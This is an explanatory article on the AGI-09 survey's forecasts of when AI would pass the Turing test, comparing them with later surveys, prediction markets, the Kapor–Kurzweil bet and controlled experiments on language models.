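# When AI Would Pass the Turing Test: The AGI-09 Survey Estimates and What Happened Next

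## The 2009 survey and the test it asked about

For the AGI-09 survey, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 attendees of a research conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in March 2009. AGI means AI that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. The attendees estimated when AI would reach four milestones: solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, passing the Turing test, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human intelligence. In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation with a human judge. The median estimates for passing it were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

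The AGI-09 survey polled only 21 people, but it is still cited, partly because for years there were few alternatives. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) traced polls on human-level AI back to 1972 and counted eleven more since 2006. Only four of those eleven appeared in academic outlets, and the AGI-09 survey was the earliest of the four.

### The conference and the authors

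The Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-09) took place in Arlington, Virginia, on March 6–9, 2009, in cooperation with AAAI, the main learned society for AI. Its *Call For Papers* promised a gathering of academic and industry researchers whose work aimed "directly toward the goal of artificial general intelligence". Only a minority of AI researchers pursued that goal. Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter (2009), in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that most had spent decades on narrow systems because the field's original goal was so hard, but that more and more of them now saw a return to it as necessary and feasible. The conference accepted 33 of its 67 submissions as full papers and added 13 position papers.

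About 100 people attended the conference. Most were academics, according to Goertzel's *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence* (2009), but there were also people from Google, GE, AT&T and Autodesk, quite a few start-up founders, and some independent researchers. Ben Goertzel, who chaired the conference, conceded that his view of its success was "rather subjective".

He wrote the survey with his father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel, and Baum. The Social Science Research Council lists Baum as a 2008 fellow in the human dimensions of global environmental change, which probably explains why the survey borrowed its method from climate research. The three published the highlights in the transhumanist magazine *h+* in February 2010, as *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). They published the full account in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*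 in January 2011, as *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011).

### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man by putting typed questions to both. The woman tries to help the interrogator. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and can also claim to be the woman. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

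Most later descriptions drop the man and the woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes a version in which the hidden parties are a machine and a person. The machine tries to make the interrogator mistake it for the person, and the person tries to help the interrogator identify them correctly. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), argued that this is close to what Turing meant. On Copeland's reading, the computer does not have to impersonate a woman. The man–woman game provides a baseline, and the machine does well if interrogators misidentify it as often as they misidentify the man. The machine may use any trick, such as denying that it is a computer, or pausing over a multiplication and then getting it wrong.

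Copeland also insisted that Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it. Success in the game would arguably show that a machine thinks, but failure would show much less, because a machine might think so differently from a person that any interrogator would spot it. Turing raised this objection himself and called it "a very strong one". It matters for forecasts of when AI will pass the test, since a highly intelligent machine could exist for years without passing.

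Turing first described a three-party test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person at the same time and decides which is human. In a 1952 radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the lone interrogator with a jury that questions one hidden party at a time. The jury has to judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the hidden party is a man. This format, with one judge or jury and one hidden party, is the two-party test. Turing also wanted judges who were not experts on machines, a condition that *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), an experiment at the University of Canterbury, took from the same discussion.

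The two forms need different scoring. In the three-party test, a judge who cannot tell the machine from the person will pick the machine as the human half the time, so 50% is a natural benchmark. The two-party test has no such benchmark, because a trusting judge might call everyone human and a suspicious judge might call no one human. A machine's score on that test means little unless we also know how often the same judges call real people human.

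Later in the 1950 paper, Turing made a prediction that has caused a good deal of confusion. He wrote that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This was a guess about the state of computing around 2000. A machine that only just fulfilled it would fool the interrogator in three games out of ten and lose the other seven.

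Many people have nonetheless treated those numbers as the pass mark. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the five minutes and the 70% belong to Turing's prediction, not to his criterion. Yet the scoring rule is still disputed, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Several accounts use the prediction as the rule, others require the machine to do better than chance, and others compare it with the man in the man–woman game. Turing also never said how many games to play. The choice of rule can decide the result. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges at a contest in June 2014 that it was human, the organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that it had passed, although it fell well short of the 50% standard.

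Respondents in 2009 had several tests to choose from. Goertzel and colleagues described the milestone to their magazine readers as "carrying on a conversation well enough to pass as a human". Respondents who asked for more detail were told verbally to think of an hour's conversation rather than five minutes.

### How the authors put the questions

The survey was an expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probability judgements from specialists when no data can settle a question. Baum (2010), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, names a 2006 study by Morgan, Adams and Keith as the survey's main model. That study asked climate experts about aerosol forcing, the effect of fine particles in the air on the Earth's energy balance. An elicitation of this kind asks each expert for a range as well as a single figure, because two experts who both name 2040 may disagree widely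 about how likely 2060 is.

*AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a review by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, reports that respondents gave a best guess for when each milestone would be reached, along with the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of reaching it. They did this once assuming ordinary funding and once assuming a huge increase, so a complete set of answers had forty dates. Goertzel and colleagues describe the increase as $100 billion a year for AGI research, but because of a typing error some respondents read $1 billion, so the answers about increased funding do not all assume the same sum.

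The survey had no question about the year by which respondents thought the chance of reaching the milestone was 50%. The figure of 2040 comes from treating their best guesses as that year, which AI Impacts considers the usual reading. This reading fits the other dates respondents gave, with the apparent exception of Participant 17, who seems to have meant something else by "best guess". The phrase could also mean the single most likely year, which comes well before the 50% year for someone who thinks the milestone might take a very long time.

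Besides dates, the authors asked whether the first AGIs would have physical bodies, which of several software approaches would produce them, whether they would need quantum computing, and whether an emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AGI to pass the Turing test. That last question uses the Turing test to represent the arrival of human-level AI, which suggests the authors thought passing it would take roughly that level of ability.

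Müller and Bostrom (2016) note in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that respondents answered on paper and not anonymously. The survey team then emailed individual follow-up questions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that 18 of the 21 replied. The follow-ups strengthen this small study because they produced reasons as well as numbers. The lack of anonymity is harder to judge. The conference chair was among those who would read the answers, which might have put pressure on doubters.

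### Who answered, and what their answers can show

Eleven of the 21 respondents worked in universities: six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar, all in AI or neighbouring fields. Goertzel and colleagues list the others as three lead researchers at independent AI research organisations, three more at information technology organisations, two researchers at large corporations, a senior administrator at a non-profit and a software patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research.

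The 21 respondents were about a fifth of the people at the conference. It is unclear how the authors found them, and Müller and Bostrom give the response rate as unknown, so we can't tell how well they represent even the other attendees. The median of 21 answers is the eleventh in order, so replacing two or three respondents could have moved it by years if the answers near the middle were far apart.

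Goertzel and colleagues defended their choice of respondents by calling them the experts "most involved in working toward the advanced AIs" in question, all of whom had thought about AGI before the survey. The researchers granted that such judgements need "multiple grains of salt", but held that expert opinion is among the best guides available. Most respondents doubted that massive funding would speed things up much, although they stood to receive the money, and the researchers took this as a sign of sincerity.

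The attendees seem to have been sincere, but the main worry is how they were selected. AI Impacts accepts that they were experts but objects that they were "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about timing. A researcher who believes that human-level AI is two centuries away has little reason to spend a long weekend in Arlington discussing how to build it. This selection would make the median estimate too early even if everyone answered honestly.

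Later surveys give some idea of how early. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Attendees of the 2012 AGI meetings gave a median year of 2040 for a 50% chance. The median was 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both the most-cited authors in AI and members of the Greek AI association. The gap of about ten years is noticeable but not enormous. The AGI group also had the highest response rate, with replies from 72 of 111 people, compared with 29 of the 100 top-cited authors, so the comparison may overstate both the outsiders' interest in the question and the insiders' confidence.

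Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that experts outside AGI would be even more cautious, and asked larger groups much the same question. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' summary, the median dates from the two expert groups, drawn from AI and robotics, were 2065 and 2061. The median among readers of an online article about a poker-playing program was 2039, almost exactly the AGI researchers' date. This casts some doubt on the idea that the AGI researchers' estimate came from special knowledge. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran their own survey in 2018, attendees of a joint meeting that included the AGI conference again expected faster progress than attendees of two mainstream AI conferences, and with less uncertainty.

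The AGI-09 results differ most from a poll that Goertzel and colleagues cited in support of them. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of respondents said machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their own results broadly "concur" with this, because in both cases a significant number of informed people thought human-level AI likely around the middle of the century, but at Dartmouth fewer than one in five did. The Dartmouth question was stricter, since a machine could hold a convincing conversation without reproducing every aspect of the mind, but the difference in wording probably doesn't explain all of the gap.

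The AGI-09 respondents were people committed to building AGI, so their medians don't represent the view of AI researchers in general. That doesn't make their estimates wrong, or show which group forecast better. Mainstream researchers were also self-selected, into a field that had largely stopped working on AGI.

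## The estimated years and how far respondents disagreed

The median years for the Turing test (2020, 2040 and 2075) may not match any one respondent's answers. Each median was taken separately, from the respondents' 10%, 50% and 90% years, and a different person can be in the middle each time. If only three people had answered, the first might have given 2015, 2025 and 2035, the second 2020, 2060 and 2200, and the third 2030, 2040 and 2075. Their medians would match the survey's, even though the first person is 90% sure of a pass by 2035 and the second sees a 10% chance that it will come after 2200.

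*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), gives the medians for two of the other milestones. For third-grade performance they are 2020, 2030 and 2075, and for Nobel-quality science 2020, 2045 and 2100. The 10% year is oddly the same for all three milestones, even though Nobel-quality science sounds much harder than schoolwork. Some respondents may have used 2020 as a round number for "about ten years from now, if things go very well". Sandberg and Bostrom noticed that people in their own survey typically rounded to the decade, so a five-year gap between two medians probably doesn't mean much.

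### The spread of best guesses

Baum and colleagues reported that the experts "strongly disagree with each other" about when AI would reach the milestones, and in what order. The magazine article by Goertzel and colleagues included a chart of the best guesses, and several readers published their own counts from it in 2010. One of the respondents, writing on a blog, read the chart as showing that 42% (nine of 21) expected a pass in ten to twenty years and 38% (eight) expected third-grade performance in the same period. Another blogger, Nader Elhefnawy, counted 15 of 21 who expected a pass by the 2040s. The other six must have named later dates or answered "never".

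On these counts, the largest group of respondents expected AI to pass the test in roughly the 2020s, well before the median year of 2040. The median falls between this early cluster and a long tail of later answers, and it could have fallen in the 2020s if two respondents had answered differently. It is therefore a poor guide to what a typical respondent believed.

The "never" answers were most common for superhuman intelligence. Elhefnawy counted nine of them, along with eleven respondents who expected it by the 2040s. This puts the median before 2050, but if two of those eleven had answered "never" instead, the median would have been "never". Elhefnawy's counts seem fairly reliable, since one of them matches a count in destinyland's *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a post on the technology site Slashdot. Both counted seven respondents who expected Nobel-quality science within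 20 years.

Goertzel and colleagues described the group as mostly optimistic about how soon AGI would come, with a few pessimists. The nine "never" answers don't necessarily contradict this, because someone can expect human-level AI soon and still doubt that it will go much further. Goertzel and colleagues also noted that even the most pessimistic respondents gave at least a 10% chance of some milestones within a few decades. This is fairly weak agreement, because the milestones could differ from one respondent to another.

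Participant 17's best guess doesn't look like a 50% year, but this hardly affects the median, because correcting one answer can move the median only as far as the next answer in order. The other twenty best guesses raise more doubt, because they could be either 50% years or the single years respondents thought most likely. A 50% year has to lie between a respondent's 25% and 75% years, but the most likely year often will too.

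Respondents disagreed at least as much about the consequences. According to Goertzel and colleagues, four of them put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60% regardless of who built the first AGI to pass the test. Only four gave the same figure whether the builder was an open-source project, the US military or a private company, and the rest disagreed about which of the three was most dangerous.

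### The implied chance for 2025 and 2030

The median estimates give a 10% chance of a pass by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. If the chance rises steadily between those years, by two percentage points a year, it is roughly 20% by 2025 and 30% by 2030.

This estimate is crude, but the straight line is not the main reason. Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long tail of late dates, to each forecast in their 2018 survey. A gamma curve that starts in 2009 and runs close to all three AGI-09 medians gives about 19% by 2025 and 29% by 2030, almost the same as the line.

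The bigger problem is that these are medians of years. To find the group's probability of a pass by 2030, one would ask each respondent for that probability and take the median or average of the answers. The result can be quite different. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when a single AI system would be able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening within 50 years, while the mean of the respondents' answers was 106 years. When the researchers combined the respondents' probabilities for each year, the group's probability reached 50% after about 56 years.

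The blog counts allow a partial check on the AGI-09 figure. If nine of the 21 respondents had 50% years in the 2020s, each of the nine gave at least a 50% chance of a pass by 2030. Counting those nine at exactly 50% and the other twelve at zero gives a minimum group average of about 21%. An average of around 30% is therefore plausible, and it may have been somewhat higher. But possibly few respondents gave a chance close to 30%, since nine were at 50% or more and several of the others thought a pass was many decades away.

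### Why more money barely changed the dates

Respondents moved their dates by only a few years when asked to assume massive new funding, according to AI Impacts. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated and capable researchers, which wouldn't take a huge budget. One argued that people would build AGI with tools developed from earlier tools, and that these would need time to mature even in a crash programme.

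Many also feared that the money would go to the wrong projects. Several mentioned well-funded programmes that had followed a single paradigm and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. A few expected massive funding to slow research down, because scholars would turn to "making money and administration", or because a rich field would become corrupt and suppress dissenting views. Baum and colleagues found scepticism about massive funding strongest where the money would go to only a few approaches. Several respondents recommended modest grants to many groups with different approaches.

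The respondent who blogged about the results was much more hopeful. He found $100 billion "a little rich", but thought that a well-designed project could almost certainly achieve human-level AGI in ten years with $2 billion to $4 billion in total. The project would first give many teams $10 million to $30 million each, then move money to the most promising.

His figures suggest that the $1 billion misprint had a limited effect. Even $1 billion a year is more than twice what he thought sufficient, and anyone who thought the field was short of ideas would give much the same answer for either sum. But a respondent who thought scale mattered might have given very different answers, so "a few years" is a rough estimate.

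No respondent mentions buying more computing power in the reasons that Goertzel and colleagues quote. By 2018 this use of money was much harder to overlook. Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed their respondents an OpenAI analysis in which the computing power used to train milestone AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months for six years. If progress depended heavily on computing power, money could have sped it up more than most of the 2009 respondents supposed.

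### How the years compare with other surveys

The 2006 Dartmouth poll and a 2007 online poll by the futurist entrepreneur Bruce Klein both asked for a date but not for probabilities. Klein asked when AI would surpass human-level intelligence and received 888 responses. Sandberg and Bostrom put the median between 2030 and 2050 and described Klein's respondents as mostly AI optimists.

Sandberg and Bostrom held their own poll at an FHI conference in January 2011. They asked about AI that could substitute for humans in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The 35 respondents disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates for when such AI would have a 50% chance of existing ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two respondents thought such AI impossible, and three gave it an eventual chance of between 50%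 and 90%, so they had no year for a 90% chance.

The table lists these results with the AGI-09 medians and the medians from Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey, as reported in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*.

| Survey and milestone | Respondents | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, third-grade performance | 21 | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| AGI-09, Turing test | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
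| AGI-09, Nobel-quality science | 21 | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| FHI 2011, virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most professions (AGI meetings) | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most professions (all groups) | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Sandberg and Bostrom called their participants "clearly somewhat more pessimistic" than those at AGI-09, especially about the 90% year. Some of the gap probably comes from the question, because their definition includes scientific creativity. The AGI-09 estimates for Nobel-quality science may therefore be the closer comparison. With those estimates, the 50% years are only five years apart, but the 90% years are still fifty years apart.

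The Turing test years almost match Müller and Bostrom's combined result, although the two surveys asked about different achievements. The match is only weak confirmation because the groups were not very independent. People from the AGI meetings supplied over 40% of Müller and Bostrom's answers, and Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), suspected that people who answer this kind of survey have "a fairly similar mental model". The same date also appears outside surveys. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports a median of about 2040 in a collection of published predictions of human-level AI. Perhaps many people interested in the subject had settled on "about thirty years away" without thinking much about which milestone they were dating.

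The 50% year was 2061 in a 2016 survey of mainstream machine learning researchers and 2047 in a 2023 survey, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, since updated). The AGI-09 date was 21 years earlier than the first estimate and seven years earlier than the second.

### From the Turing test to human-level AI

That list includes the AGI-09 survey as a forecast of human-level AI, using its Turing test medians of 2020, 2040 and 2075 for the 10%, 50% and 90% years. The survey had no milestone called "human-level AI", so AI Impacts had to choose one of its four milestones to represent it. The 50% year would have been 2030 if AI Impacts had chosen third-grade performance, earlier than in any other survey on the list. Choosing Nobel-quality science would have made the 50% year 2045 and the 90% year 2100.

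Baum and colleagues encouraged this reading by presenting their findings as a forecast of human-level AI. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the futurist think tank IEET, also cites the survey on how soon AGI might arrive, though it calls the sample "admittedly biased".

Using the Turing test years this way assumes that a machine would pass at about the time it matched people's general abilities. Respondents who thought a machine could pass much earlier by talking cleverly would have given a later date for human-level AI than for the test, and those who thought imitating a person was harder than matching human intelligence would have given an earlier one.

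Merely rewording a question can also shift the dates a great deal. In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, summarised by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away. When the question was about AI outperforming humans at all jobs, which was meant to be logically equivalent, the median was 120 years away. Passing a conversation test and reaching human-level AI differ more than those two wordings do. AI Impacts warns that people sometimes take "Turing test capable" to mean only able to hold a normal conversation, and that the 21 respondents may not have used the same definition.

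## What respondents took passing to mean

The survey asked when AI would pass the Turing test without specifying a version. When respondents asked about this, the authors advised them to think of an hour-long conversation because, according to AI Impacts, chatbots might game a five-minute one. They gave this advice aloud, and it is unknown how many of the 21 respondents heard it.

The worry about chatbots was topical. In October 2008, five months before the conference, five programs competed at the University of Reading for the Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest. *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* (Strickland, 2008) reported that none fooled the target 30% of judges, but several came close and all fooled at least one. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* says the contest used both of Turing's formats, with two-party tests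 in the preliminary round and three-party tests in the final.

Anyone who had that contest in mind, with its short chats and 30% target, should have expected a pass within a few years. But the median year for even a 10% chance was 2020, so at least 11 of the 21 respondents gave 2020 or later. Most respondents were probably thinking of a much harder test, whether or not they had heard the advice.

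The advice specified only the length of the conversation. It left open who the judges would be, whether they would compare the machine with a real person, and what score would count as a pass. These choices can matter more than length. For example, a machine may well pass an hour-long test with a friendly stranger more easily than a five-minute test with a chatbot researcher.

### Social conversation or general intelligence

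There is evidence for two quite different readings of the milestone. In the first, the test is ordinary social conversation, and a machine passes if it can chat as a person does. The magazine article's wording, about conversing well enough to pass as human, fits this reading. So does a remark from the journal article, quoted by AI Impacts. Baum and his co-authors were surprised that some respondents expected Nobel-level science before a pass on the Turing test. Going by how people develop, they wrote, one might expect such science to take much longer than "a social conversation, as in the Turing Test".

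AI Impacts concludes from this remark and from the one-hour advice that the authors, at least, had normal social conversation in mind, rather than a test of everything a person can do through text. The advice is weaker support than the remark, because it ruled out a test that chatbots could win by being good at small talk, and the authors had little reason to do that if small talk was all they wanted.

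On the other reading, passing marks the arrival of general intelligence. The best evidence is the question about harm to humanity from "the first AGI that can pass the Turing test", which would be an odd question to ask about a machine that could only chat. Goertzel and colleagues also introduced the question's three cases (open-source, military and commercial) as ways human-level AGI might develop.

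Several respondents worried most about the AGI itself, while others worried about the people who would control it. In a comment on the general effects of AGI, one respondent predicted that within thirty years computers could probably do virtually all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers "for pennies an hour". That would be about 2039, almost exactly the median year for a 50% chance of passing the Turing test. One comment can't show what the whole group meant, but this respondent clearly expected machines of that period to do more than converse well.

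The harm question can be read more narrowly. It is about the first AGI to pass, so a chatbot without general intelligence could have passed earlier. A respondent could have expected such a chatbot to pass in the 2020s and still answered the harm question about a much more capable machine built decades later.

Perhaps the authors held both views. The test required conversation, and they may have assumed that only a generally intelligent machine could keep one up for an hour. That was reasonable in 2009, when chatbots were struggling to fool a third of their judges in a few minutes. But the respondents may not have shared this assumption.

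The respondent who blogged about the results, whom Goertzel and colleagues had quoted without naming, had a much harder test in mind than the magazine's wording suggests. He wrote that he had always assumed the judges would understand psychiatry, brain function and AI, and he thought such judges could "smoke out a sub-human intelligence relatively quickly".

He suspected that other respondents had set the bar lower. Slightly more of them expected an early Turing test pass than early third-grade performance, and he thought the fame of ELIZA, a 1960s program that fooled some people into thinking they were reading a doctor's words, might explain why. The difference was a single respondent, so it hardly needs an explanation, but his account shows that two people could give the same year and mean very different achievements.

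### Would Nobel-quality science come first?

Respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would come last, or at the same time as another milestone. They disagreed about the order of the other three, and some thought the Turing test would be harder than Nobel-quality science.

One respondent argued that the science would be easier because it is more sophisticated, since a machine taking the Turing test must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another thought that both milestones required the same types of intelligence, but that the Turing test also required faking human irrationality, imperfection and emotion. The respondent who later blogged added that human minds get bored, wander off task and care about sex, which would probably get in the way of science. He saw no good reason to spend time and money building these traits into a computer.

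The argument assumes that a machine able to pass would already have the intelligence of a great scientist and would need acting skills as well. But most people could not do Nobel-quality science, and they pass as human without trouble. A machine has to match only the person it is competing against, for as long as the conversation lasts. It would need to hide superior abilities only if it had them, and some, such as fast arithmetic, are easy to hide.

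The respondents also seem to have pictured engineers building a powerful mind first and adding human failings afterwards. Developers instead train language models to predict text that people wrote, which already contains digressions, moods and mistakes. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* quotes the cognitive scientist Cameron Jones, who says it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". Popular AI (2026), in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, describes a study published that May in which models were more convincing when told to act like ordinary people instead of polished assistants. So the respondents were right that a capable machine might have to disguise its usual manner, but they overestimated how hard this would be, at least for the five- and fifteen-minute conversations that Jones was discussing. The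 cost objection also looks weak, since a written instruction costs little.

A better version of the argument comes from a commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of forecasts posted on an effective altruism forum, who pointed out that people might still find ways to tell an AI from a human "long after AI becomes economically transformative". An expert judge with plenty of time needs only one reliable giveaway, which may have nothing to do with intelligence. The commenter also noted that an AI could pass a demanding Turing test and have little economic effect, perhaps because of regulation or because it cost too much to replace human workers.

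Whether the Turing test is harder than Nobel-quality science depends a lot on which version of the test is meant. The blogging respondent assumed expert judges and expected the test to be very hard. The survey paper compared the test to social conversation and predicted it would be easier than the science. Much of the dispute may have been about the test rather than AI, but this can't be checked without knowing which version each respondent had in mind.

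The third-grade milestone had a similar problem. AI Impacts describes it as passing an online third-grade test, which is narrower than the magazine's wording. One respondent noted that advances in language processing might let a program pass the exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

People still disagree about what passing means. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes three views of language models: they have passed and show signs of intelligence, they have passed without being intelligent, or they haven't passed. A written rule for passing would at least settle whether a machine had passed, and one existed seven years before the AGI-09 survey.

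In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet that none would. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if he wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if the inventor Ray Kurzweil wins.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three, one for each side and one neutral, chooses three judges and three human foils, who are the people the judges compare with the computer. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours. The foils and the computer all try to seem human and may invent life stories. The rules also define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, internally or externally,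 which seems to stop judges from consulting an AI.

To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- Each judge labels each candidate human or machine. At least two of the three judges must label the computer human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median rank of two or more of the three foils.

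For example, if the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 3, its median is 3. It meets the ranking condition if at least two foils have medians of 3 or lower.

The ranking condition will usually be the harder one to meet. If each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, any computer that meets the ranking condition has also convinced at least two judges that it is human. The labels can change the result only when judges call several candidates machines.

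With three judges, luck also has a large effect on the result. If a machine imitated people so well that the judges ranked the four candidates at random, it would meet the ranking condition in only 9 cases out of 16, or about 56% of the time. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't say how many the computer has to pass, and the committee would have to settle this before a result meant much. If the trials were independent, such a machine would have an 18% chance of passing all three and a 92% chance of passing at least one.

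### A test with expert judges

*When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, requires at least two consecutive hours of conversation. All the judges and foils need expert knowledge of current AI and how it fails, and all of them have to try to expose the machine. This standard is fairly close to what the blogging respondent said he had assumed, and stricter than the bet, which doesn't require expert judges.

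The pass mark is low, though. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the foils. With five foils, it could pass even if half of the expert judges correctly identified it as the impostor, which is three times the one-in-six rate expected from random guessing. A machine that nobody could detect could still fail.

In October 2025, the median forecast for this question was 10 May 2029, from 175 forecasters. The middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033. Two months earlier, the median on Metaculus was 10 March 2029, so the forecast had barely moved. If the AGI-09 respondents had this kind of test in mind, their 50% year was about eleven years later than the 2025 forecasters' median.

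Forecasters were more confident about the bet. Barnett (2020) put it to Metaculus users in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 the forecast from 525 forecasters was 85%. But in November 2025, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, a play-money prediction market, listed the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 as only 52%.

Another Manifold market shows how little some of these figures can be trusted. Manifold's *AGI When?* asks for the year in which an AI capable of passing a high-quality, adversarial Turing test will exist. The expected year was 2032 in December 2025 and 2046 in May 2026. This figure is an average, not a median, so bets on the last years of the scale raise it sharply. Since the scale ends at 2050, an average of 2046 leaves at most a 20% chance of a pass by 2030. No obvious development in those five months made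 AI look fourteen years further from passing, so the swing probably had more to do with how traders expected the market to resolve.

Commenters on Manifold gave some reasons for doubt. One trader didn't think anyone had planned an actual test. Another argued that no developer would train an AI to lie as much as the bet's test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the rules as written, however capable AI becomes. This is the old argument that there is no reason to build an imitator, and it is more persuasive for two hours of questioning than for five minutes.

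Kapor and Kurzweil's bet continued after the 2014 announcement that Eugene Goostman had passed, as Knibbs reported at the time in *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet*. It was still open in April 2026. Under the rules, Kurzweil or a committee member can call a session before 2029 by paying for it or raising the money, and a final session is due in 2029. Some traders thought one of the two men might concede before then.

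## Controlled Turing tests of language models

Researchers have tested language models in much shorter conversations than the two-hour interviews of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, but with better controls than the chatbot contests of 2008 and 2014. In the most thorough of these experiments, Jones and Bergen (2026) found that judges could not reliably tell people from three language models given persona prompts (instructions to act like a particular sort of person). They first posted their results in March 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), and added a longer test before the journal *PNAS* published the paper in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In earlier two-party tests, judges had taken GPT-4 for human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77%.

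### How Jones and Bergen ran the test

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits for paid studies. Each played eight games, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. The judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human and gave a reason. The machines replied after a delay based on the length of the messages. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, in which the typical conversation had eight messages.

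Jones and Bergen gave some models a minimal prompt, which told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. This prompt also included the participants' instructions and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen the persona prompt after testing five prompts and seven models. They then preregistered the main experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance, which kept them from choosing a definition of passing to suit the results.

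A model passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, meaning that judges were no better than chance at finding the human. Any machine would pass under this rule if the judges weren't trying, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, the rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If judges had picked ELIZA as the human about half the time, the other results would have been meaningless.

The table gives the win rates for each group of judges.

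| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
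| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Judges spotted ELIZA about three times in four, so they could detect a weak machine. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt over the real person almost as often. The students were harder to fool than the Prolific judges, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but most of them still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student.

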